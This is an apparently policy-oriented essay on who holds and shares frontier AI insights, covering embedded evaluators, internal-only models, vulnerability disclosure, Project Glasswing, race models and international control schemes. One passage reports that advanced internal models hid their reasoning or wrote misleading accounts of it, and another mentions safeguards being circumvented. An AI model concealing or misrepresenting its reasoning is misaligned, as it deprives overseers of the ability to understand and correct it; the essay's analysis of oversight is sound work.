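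Recent history suggests that a board's power over a chief executive has limits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The OpenAI case also shows how much power employees have when a company can't work without them. They used it to support a chief executive, but they could also use it against one. They would lose much of that power if models did most of the research.

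### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by bringing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, although it can require some redactions.

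Anthropic said it can't show the public everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to see the evidence, understand its systems almost as well as it does, and report their conclusions.

METR's first reports under this approach show how well it can work and what its limits are. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators read a private version of Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research, along with other unpublished data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But they partly disagreed with the company, and said publicly that those models had plausibly already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

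METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers couldn't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a fair description of a capability insight. The evaluators could judge the danger and state their main conclusions freely, but only Anthropic and the few outsiders it had let in possessed the knowledge.

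The redactions have a good justification, since publishing the details could help less careful developers catch up. But they also protect Anthropic's lead over careful ones, and the public can't tell which reason mattered more for any given redaction. It helps that METR could say when redactions affected its findings, because readers then at least know that something important is missing.

Critics doubt that such a group can restrain the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article from a month before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research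 centre with some of them.

METR has a weaker position than a government bank supervisor, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Anthropic could end METR's access, although it would have to explain why to the public. So METR is better placed to expose an abuse than to stop one. It would be most useful if others, such as the board, a regulator or the company's employees, were ready to act on what it reported.

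OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November 2026, when it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Several evaluators are less likely than one friendly group to overlook a problem, but the agreed scopes may leave some areas that none of them examines.

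Embedded evaluators mostly examine whether models are dangerous. With access like an employee's, they might also notice an executive using a model to gain power, but only if they happened to see the relevant records. A company could make them much more likely to notice by asking them to review how its most senior people use its strongest models.

### Keeping the best models inside

The question of who can watch these companies became more urgent in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal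 use only.

A company that kept a model for internal use would still have it write code, run experiments and design products, and might sell the results, so this would not be a study-only strategy. Internal use would keep the model away from criminals, but it would give the company an AI workforce and exclusive access to the model's abilities. Forethought predicted in 2025 that developers would withhold the most powerful abilities from the public for safety reasons, and that the resulting gap would make a coup more likely.

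Employees who argue for keeping a model internal may mean well, but their argument also suits a company that wants an advantage over its customers. A decision made for safety and one made for power would look the same to outsiders, because in both cases the company would announce that the model is too dangerous to release.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers its own use of models, but didn't say who outside the company should be able to prevent misuse. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

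Mills also reports that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. That weakens the case for loose study, because people who question such a model may not know why it gave a particular answer. Strict study would also be hard, because someone would have to find the real reasoning in the model's internal activity.

### Would public release be safer?

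Releasing every model's weights would reduce exclusive access, but nobody could take back a dangerous model once people had copied it. People can already use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn security fixes into working attacks, and a model that could help design a biological weapon would be far more dangerous.

A simple calculation is one reason to prefer few holders. If each of five carefully chosen holders had a 1% chance per year of misusing a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5%. With 1,000 people who each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 63%. If a single misuse could kill millions, five holders would be much safer, even though each is ten times as likely to cause harm.

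This calculation leaves out how others could respond to misuse. If five groups had the same political insights and one used them to try to take over a country, the other four might recognise the methods and warn people. If only one group had them, perhaps nobody else would understand what was happening. So giving more groups access mostly adds danger when the insights concern weapons that are hard to defend against, but with political strategy it also adds people who can resist misuse. Forethought therefore proposes sharing strategic abilities widely but keeping military ones under the oversight of several government bodies.

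Developers also have options between secrecy and full release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organisations in June. This gave more people a chance to find and repair weaknesses without a full release. But Anthropic still decided who counted as trusted, and a large bank was more likely to qualify than a critic of the company.

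The argument for a few accountable holders depends heavily on whether someone outside can learn what the holders know, understand it, and make them stop. METR can partly do the first two at Anthropic, but it can't compel the company to do anything. Governments can compel companies, but heads of state are among the people Forethought worries about most. Putting all frontier research under a single government project would make the weights easier to guard, but would remove the rival developers who could best judge what the project had learned.

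A company could publish most of the scientific findings from a model while keeping dangerous weights private, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their mathematics. This would shrink the advantage of the people who study the model without giving the model to criminals. But the company would choose what to publish, and outsiders would need someone with access to its records to tell them whether it had withheld anything.

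## Who should be told of a dangerous finding, and when?

A company that decides to share a finding also has to choose whom to tell first. If its model finds a way to break into hospital computers, publishing the method would give it to attackers before hospitals could protect themselves. Telling nobody would leave the hospitals exposed to anyone else who found it. Security researchers have faced this choice for decades, and most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

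### Repair first, publish later

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in a program warns its developers privately and sets a deadline for making the flaw public. The developers can then prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline gives them a reason to hurry, because they might never fix a flaw they could keep secret indefinitely.

The usual deadline is 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter ones for flaws that the company reports from January 2027:

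1. A human researcher normally confirms the flaw, and Anthropic reports it privately, with a suggested repair if it has one.
2. The developers get 30 days to repair a serious flaw and 45 days for any other. If they are making progress, they can ask for 14 more.
3. If they don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.
4. Anthropic announces the flaw when the deadline passes or a repair comes out, whichever happens first.
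5. After a repair comes out, it usually waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the repair.

Developers get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, since by then secrecy mostly helps the attackers.

Short deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws. But volunteers maintain many widely used programs in their spare time, so 30 days isn't long for them to fix a flaw. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with projects that are due to receive many reports, and it can extend the deadline for unusually difficult repairs.

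### When a government wants to keep the flaw

A government agency that finds a flaw may prefer to use it for spying rather than disclose it. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials weigh the government's competing interests, or "equities". According to National Law Review's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017), the agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, and other agencies with an interest agree or object. An Equities Review Board then makes the final decision. The NSA provides the secretariat.

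Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, but also departments that do less spying, such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users could protect themselves. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work. It also considers how American companies and foreign allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

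The board should keep a flaw secret only if the intelligence it yields is worth more than the expected harm. If a flaw yields intelligence worth $10 million a year and an attacker could use it to do $500 million of damage, the board should disclose it once the yearly chance of that damage exceeds 2%. RAND's average lifetime for an exploit implies a 13.5% yearly chance that someone else will find the flaw, but not everyone who finds a flaw uses it to do damage.

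Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in a statement reproduced in *Document* (Sauter, 2017). He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because other countries would keep using theirs. He also doubted that American disclosures would close the flaws that adversaries exploit. That doubt is harder to defend if everyone searches with similar models, because different searchers would then be more likely to find the same flaws.

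Outsiders can't judge how well the board chooses. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of those, about a quarter, were disclosed after a delay, when officials reconsidered cases from earlier years. The office doesn't publish how many flaws the government kept, and it doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws developers repaired. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that the law requires public figures going back to 2018, but that the office had released them only for 2023. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first.

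The Vulnerabilities Equities Process also has a weak legal basis. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a critic, Andi Wilson, warning that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes writing it into law with disclosure as the default.

### EternalBlue

In the best-known failure of this kind, the NSA found a flaw in the software that Windows computers use to share files and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The exploit could take over a computer across a network without its user clicking anything. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it.

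Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue, a month later, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June other attackers combined EternalBlue with additional tools in a program called NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The American government, which had kept EternalBlue secret, blamed two of its adversaries for the attacks, North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

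Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and computers with the patch were safe from the exploit. Late disclosure was therefore much better than none. But if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far fewer vulnerable machines would have remained. The NSA hasn't published what it learned by using EternalBlue, so outsiders can't compare the gain with the damage.

That November the White House published the VEP's charter, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concerns about the government's hoarding of exploits. A hoarded exploit can be stolen, and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, points out that others may also observe it when its holder uses it. A company that stores flaws without using them avoids the second risk but still has to protect them from thieves.

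### Flaws that nobody can patch in a month

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) covers flaws that government agencies submit, and it doesn't require a company to submit flaws its AI model finds. The company can tell the software's developers, the government, both or neither. If it tells only the government, officials may want to use the flaw before anyone repairs it. Telling the developers at the same time largely prevents this.

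A flaw in a mathematical method has no single developer to notify. Thousands of organisations may have built the method into their products, and each has to replace it. Anthropic's policy, which covers flaws in software, provides for findings that affect many projects at once and for exceptionally complex repairs. But a 30-day deadline is too short for work that takes years, and an open-ended extension removes the pressure to finish.

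Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw in any month. Attackers will find it before defenders repair it about 6% of the time if the repair takes three months, and about 62% of the time if it takes four years. Immediately publishing how to exploit the flaw would be worse in both cases. But the finder can't stay silent until everyone is ready, because people won't replace a method they believe is sound.

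In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a design flaw in the system that matches website names to computers. He met secretly with engineers from the affected companies, which released their repairs together in July. Kaminsky had asked others not to speculate about the details for a month, but the details came out within two weeks. Many organisations had kept the secret for several months, but the repairs gave experts enough information to work out the flaw.

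The other case concerns MD5, a method for making a short fingerprint of a file so that people can check that nobody has altered it. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2008 researchers used the weakness to forge a certificate that web browsers trusted. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program whose makers had used a related attack to disguise it as a Microsoft update. By then defenders had known about the weakness for eight years, but some still hadn't replaced MD5.

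It therefore makes sense to publish a warning early and withhold the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026. But defenders then have to spend money on a danger they can't inspect. Independent experts who have seen the evidence can help by confirming the danger, if the public trusts them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried a different approach, giving chosen defenders both the model and its findings. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

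Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to the model: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves each partner largely free to decide what to share.

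The partners found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

Repairs went much more slowly, especially in open-source software. By May, developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to send reports less often. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard shows the status of findings of every severity as of 2 November.

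| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent to developers | 5,087 |
| Reports that developers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that developers repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. Nearly 33,000 remained unreported, and if even half of those are real, Anthropic knows of more than 16,000 flaws that it hasn't told the developers about. It built up this stockpile unintentionally, because its models find flaws much faster than people can check and report them, and each one has to be checked and reported by a person.

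Meanwhile, other people are finding some of the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A thief who copied the full list would get a large collection of possible attacks, although turning a flaw into a working exploit takes more work.

Anthropic lets outsiders check some of this by posting hashes of findings before it can publish the details. Each hash is a fingerprint of the text, like MD5's, but made with a newer method that nobody is publicly known to have broken. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The public ledger held 7,349 hashes in November. A developer that only studied its models could do the same for its other insights, and people could later see how long it had kept each one private. But outsiders can't tell from the hashes whether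 a company has listed everything it knows.

### Did it create a privileged group?

The launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world. A large bank with Mythos Preview could find its own weaknesses before criminals did, and criminals might then turn to smaller banks without it. Anthropic said that Glasswing gave the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage", and meant it as a benefit. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, objected that a few early cases were settling who gets advance notice, mostly without input from people who run disclosure programmes. Aspen Digital noted, as several researchers had, that Anthropic hadn't released the raw data behind its results.

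Much of the benefit reaches people outside the group. When Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the smaller bank. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* welcomed the inclusion of open-source maintainers, which it called a first for an arrangement of this kind. The objection applies more strongly to partners that use the model to protect only their own private systems.

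About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, joined Project Glasswing in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it almost inevitably excludes small organisations. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the early members had a limited head start. In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply.

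The American government also decided who could have access. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a newer version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was under similar federal restrictions, according to *Policy Pulse*. A foreign hospital or water company that depended on such a model couldn't be sure of keeping access.

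A study-only strategy would allow sharing the model's findings but not the model itself. Glasswing's results suggest that this would harm open-source software less than it seems, because open-source projects are short of people to check and repair flaws. Partners would lose more, because they could no longer use the model to examine private code that they don't want to show Anthropic, or to write repairs, as many of them do now.

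### What should a developer be open about?

Coordinated disclosure is meant for problems that someone can repair, leaving everyone better off. Many insights don't fit that description: a better way to train models, for example, needs no repair, and publishing it could help careless developers as much as careful ones.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated two problems that openness might affect. The control problem is how to make AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls powerful AI uses it for the common good. Openness can help with one while making the other worse.

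Publishing scientific ideas and code tends to narrow the gap between competitors. If a developer needed six months to make a finished system safe, and a rival was only three months behind, it would lose its lead by stopping to do that work. A developer that is far ahead can also adopt safety measures that make its system slower and still stay ahead. For these reasons Bostrom thought that openness about science and code could make the control problem harder when very advanced AI was near. He also thought that openness would make one small group less likely to capture all the benefits.

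In a footnote, Bostrom calculates how strongly secrecy can favour large groups. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes *k* separate ideas, and that a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one in a given time. A larger group with a probability *q* for each idea is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. With *p* at 10%, a group of ten has a *q* of about 65%. If the project needs five secret ideas, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of the five are public, it is only 6.5 times as likely. Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic, but it suggests that publishing even some capability insights could greatly help small competitors keep up.

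Openness would also give more people a chance to add the final idea. Bostrom worried that a small group might then take control of the future if everyone already had the necessary computers. If computers were scarce, openness would instead favour the governments and companies that could buy them. The second case looks closer to the situation in 2026.

Bostrom was more positive about other kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its ability, which they can test. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, since rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to rush. He thought openness about what a system can do had mixed effects, because it would help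 societies prepare and governments intervene but might also make rivals hurry.

Developers could try to gain the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later. Bostrom pointed out that if they can stop sharing whenever they like, their early openness gives others little assurance that they will share the benefits in the end.

### How knowing a rival's ability can raise the danger

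*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about haste mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

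The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

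Consider what happens when everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can discourage the challenge only if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

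Teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, all choose the same level, μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Teams that know only their own capability *x* choose *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
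|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains little, on average, by cutting its precautions slightly, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut them. But in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the risk is lower when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

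The race model applies to disclosure because publishing a finding can reveal how capable the unreleased AI behind it is. A company that announces a proof of a famous theorem tells its rivals something about its lead, even if the theorem has no practical use. If the finding also helps rivals improve their own AI, the lead shrinks. Under full enmity, cutting a lead from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the leader's safety level from 60% to 30%.

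The model also fits a study-only project badly in other ways. In the model, disaster comes from finishing an unsafe AI, but a study-only developer never puts its AI to work. The model has a single winner, but several teams can hold the same insight and profit from it at different times. It also counts any AI that works as intended as a success, even if the winner uses it to rule a country. Its payoffs cover only the teams and leave out everyone else's interest in who wins.

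The teams in the model also can't negotiate. In practice, governments that want to agree on limits need a way to know what the other side has, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust. The model is good evidence that revealing a narrow lead can be dangerous, but it gives much less reason to hide an AI model's abilities from a regulator or an outside evaluator who isn't racing.

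### Four ways to handle a finding

A developer with a dangerous finding can tell nobody, tell only its government, tell selected defenders, or publish everything.

| Policy | Who gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The holder | Nobody repairs the problem, and others may find or steal the secret |
| Government only | Officials who defend the country, and its spies | Agencies may use the finding instead of fixing it, and other countries stay exposed |
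| Selected defenders | The chosen organisations, and everyone who uses what they repair | The holder may choose badly, and more people can leak the secret |
| Full publication | Other researchers, defenders, rivals and attackers | Attackers may act before defenders, and careless developers may catch up |

Silence rarely makes sense for a flaw that defenders can repair. It is easier to justify for a recipe for a biological weapon, which an attacker might need months to use and defenders might need years to counter. Even then, it works only while others can't or won't make the same discovery. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane found that OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, which started with the weaker versions, depended on coordination with others who could build the same model. Two researchers released their own copy of the largest version that August, about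 three months before OpenAI released the original.

Telling only the government makes sense when a finding calls for a national response, such as evidence that a foreign army has compromised the power grid. It is a poor choice for political insights. If someone learned from a model how to make voters distrust an honest election, telling the head of government would give the method to a person with a reason to use it. Publishing a general description would be safer, because voters are the people who need to defend themselves.

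Disclosure to selected parties works best for software, where a few companies can protect millions of customers. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the case for making disclosure a national and international effort that also includes infrastructure operators and emergency services. It warns that old, unsupported systems may have no developer left to tell.

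Capability insights are the hardest case, because publishing them could speed up a dangerous race and keeping them secret could leave one company far ahead of everyone else. A developer can tell outside evaluators what it has found and how much it matters, and publish any safety methods, while keeping the technique private. This gives careless rivals less help, but the developer keeps its lead, so the evaluators need enough access to notice if it starts to abuse that lead.

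A company holding a dangerous finding can tell more people later but can't make anyone forget it, so it has good reason to start by telling only a few. But each month of delay gives the company another month to profit from the finding. Setting the date of the next disclosure in advance and giving a copy of the finding to someone outside the company would make it harder for temporary secrecy to become permanent.

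## What arrangements for shared control and shared benefit have been proposed?

A company that discloses its findings one at a time can stop whenever it likes. Other proposals would give outsiders a lasting right to use a model, to help run the project that builds it, or to receive some of the money it earns. These proposals differ widely in how much outsiders would learn.

### Sharing access

Forethought's report on coups recommends that several independent groups be able to use the most powerful models. The developer would still hold the weights, and access to each ability would depend on how dangerous it is. People who protect critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Employees and auditors would share access to AI research abilities, so that nobody could use them alone to build a secret loyalty into a model. The public would normally get the models' help with strategy. If that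 proved too disruptive, the help would still go to the company's staff and board, auditors, every political party and foreign governments.

An opposition party could then use the same model as the president's advisers. If it thought to ask how a leader might abuse an emergency law, it could extract the same insight they could. The developer would still make most decisions, although Forethought also wants contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects.

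A developer could cheat most easily by sharing an older model and keeping a better one for insiders. Forethought proposes that independent auditors check which models the developer has, who uses them and how much computing power they use. The developer could also withdraw access altogether unless a law or contract prevented it.

The main objection to shared access, as with public release, is that more people could misuse or leak what they get. Forethought replies that even the abilities it would keep from the public are safer with several bodies that monitor each other than with a single user.

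Shared access is harder to arrange under a strict study-only strategy, because nobody puts questions to the model. Other groups would have to examine the weights. A group without an interpretability team, such as a political party, would depend on someone else's account of what the model had learned.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American models before release, METR has staff inside Anthropic, and Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to a model. But no company is known to give opposition parties or foreign governments the same access as its own executives.

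### Countries without frontier models

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Most other countries rent access to foreign models, and they learned in June 2026 that they could lose that access quickly.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos, the more specialised model. Fable became available abroad again on 1 July,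 with tighter safeguards. Businesses in allied countries had been without it for nearly three weeks, with no warning and no right to compensation under their contracts.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guarantees of continued access to frontier AI models. The country that produces the models would consult its allies before restricting access, publish its reasons, make exceptions for allies and offer them a remedy if it cut them off. The developer would still hold the model, and the producing country would make the final decision. A customer country could cheat by passing its access on to someone else, as could the producing country by ignoring the guarantee in an emergency.

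Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal, so Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Few countries could afford their own frontier AI developer, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that they keep a copy of an open-weight model and enough computers to run it. They estimate that the computers would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

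Such a model would be useful but weaker than the best closed models. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20 tasks with their safeguards turned off. Moonshot has since released a better model, but the developers of closed models have improved theirs too.

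Some people think the danger is exaggerated, because controls on software tend to fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a country shut out for months while models improve quickly suffers real harm.

Governments have made some bargains of this kind. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI. But a guarantee of access covers only models that a developer offers to customers. If the developer studies its best model without offering it to customers, other countries would have to negotiate for the findings instead.

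### The plan to share atomic energy

In 1946 the American government considered giving up its atomic monopoly. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) described how it might do so. Robert Oppenheimer had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who led the government committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of five consultants that wrote most of it.

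*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that countries couldn't rely on a ban, even with inspectors to enforce it. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do safer work under licence. The Authority would also do its own research, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. Outside evaluators of AI could have the same problem if they never work on frontier models themselves.

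The American monopoly rested on both knowledge and factories, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats them separately. A committee of scientists had already sorted the country's atomic secrets into three classes: those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to keep until international controls were working. Negotiators from other countries would need the first class and about a third of the second to understand the proposal and be satisfied that the Americans weren't withholding anything relevant. The Authority would then receive practical knowledge as it began work in each field, starting with mining and perhaps ending with weapons.

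The consultants accepted that a dishonest country could use the early disclosures to build its own bomb. They thought the disclosures might save that country about a year, or no time at all. The United States would still have its plants during the transition, so it would remain ahead if the plan collapsed.

The Authority couldn't have stopped an army from seizing a plant, so it would have spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. The consultants expected that the country would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond. With an AI project, they would have much less time, because a government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could start asking it questions the same day.

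President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no country could veto the punishments. Under his version, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't go ahead without Soviet agreement.

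The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The American version would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines to foreigners and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had some. The Soviet version would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concluded that the Soviet Union saw the American plan as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. Boudreaux expects rivals to distrust any AI proposal that does the same. Stalin, who was already building a bomb, might have rejected every version anyway.

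### Joint AI projects

Researchers have proposed several ways for countries to develop advanced AI together. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding treaty requires the laboratory to publish its results and forbids military work. Another is Intelsat, an international organisation that built a worldwide communications satellite system and gave its largest users the most votes.

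In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded nonprofit laboratories. The laboratories would work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI, and several governments would supervise them. With more than one laboratory, a failure or takeover at one wouldn't compromise all the work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. The partnership would be modeled on the F-35 fighter aircraft program, in which the United States developed the plane with money and parts from its allies.

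| Project | Who would hold the model | Who could read its insights | Who would decide | How a member could cheat or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-like laboratory | The laboratory | Everyone, if it kept CERN's publication rule | Member countries, with one vote each | Steal the weights, or stop paying |
| Bengio's network | Several nonprofit laboratories | The laboratories and their supervisors, plus the public for safe findings | Each laboratory, within shared rules | Take over the laboratory on its own territory |
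| Intelsat-like project | Nine founding countries, each with part of the encrypted weights | Mainly the project's staff and contractors | The United States on most questions, a larger majority on major ones | Seize a data centre, or leave with what its citizens had learned |
| US-led partnership | A project in the United States, and perhaps licensed users in allied countries | Mainly the United States | The US government, after consulting allies | Allies could withdraw, and the United States could ignore them |

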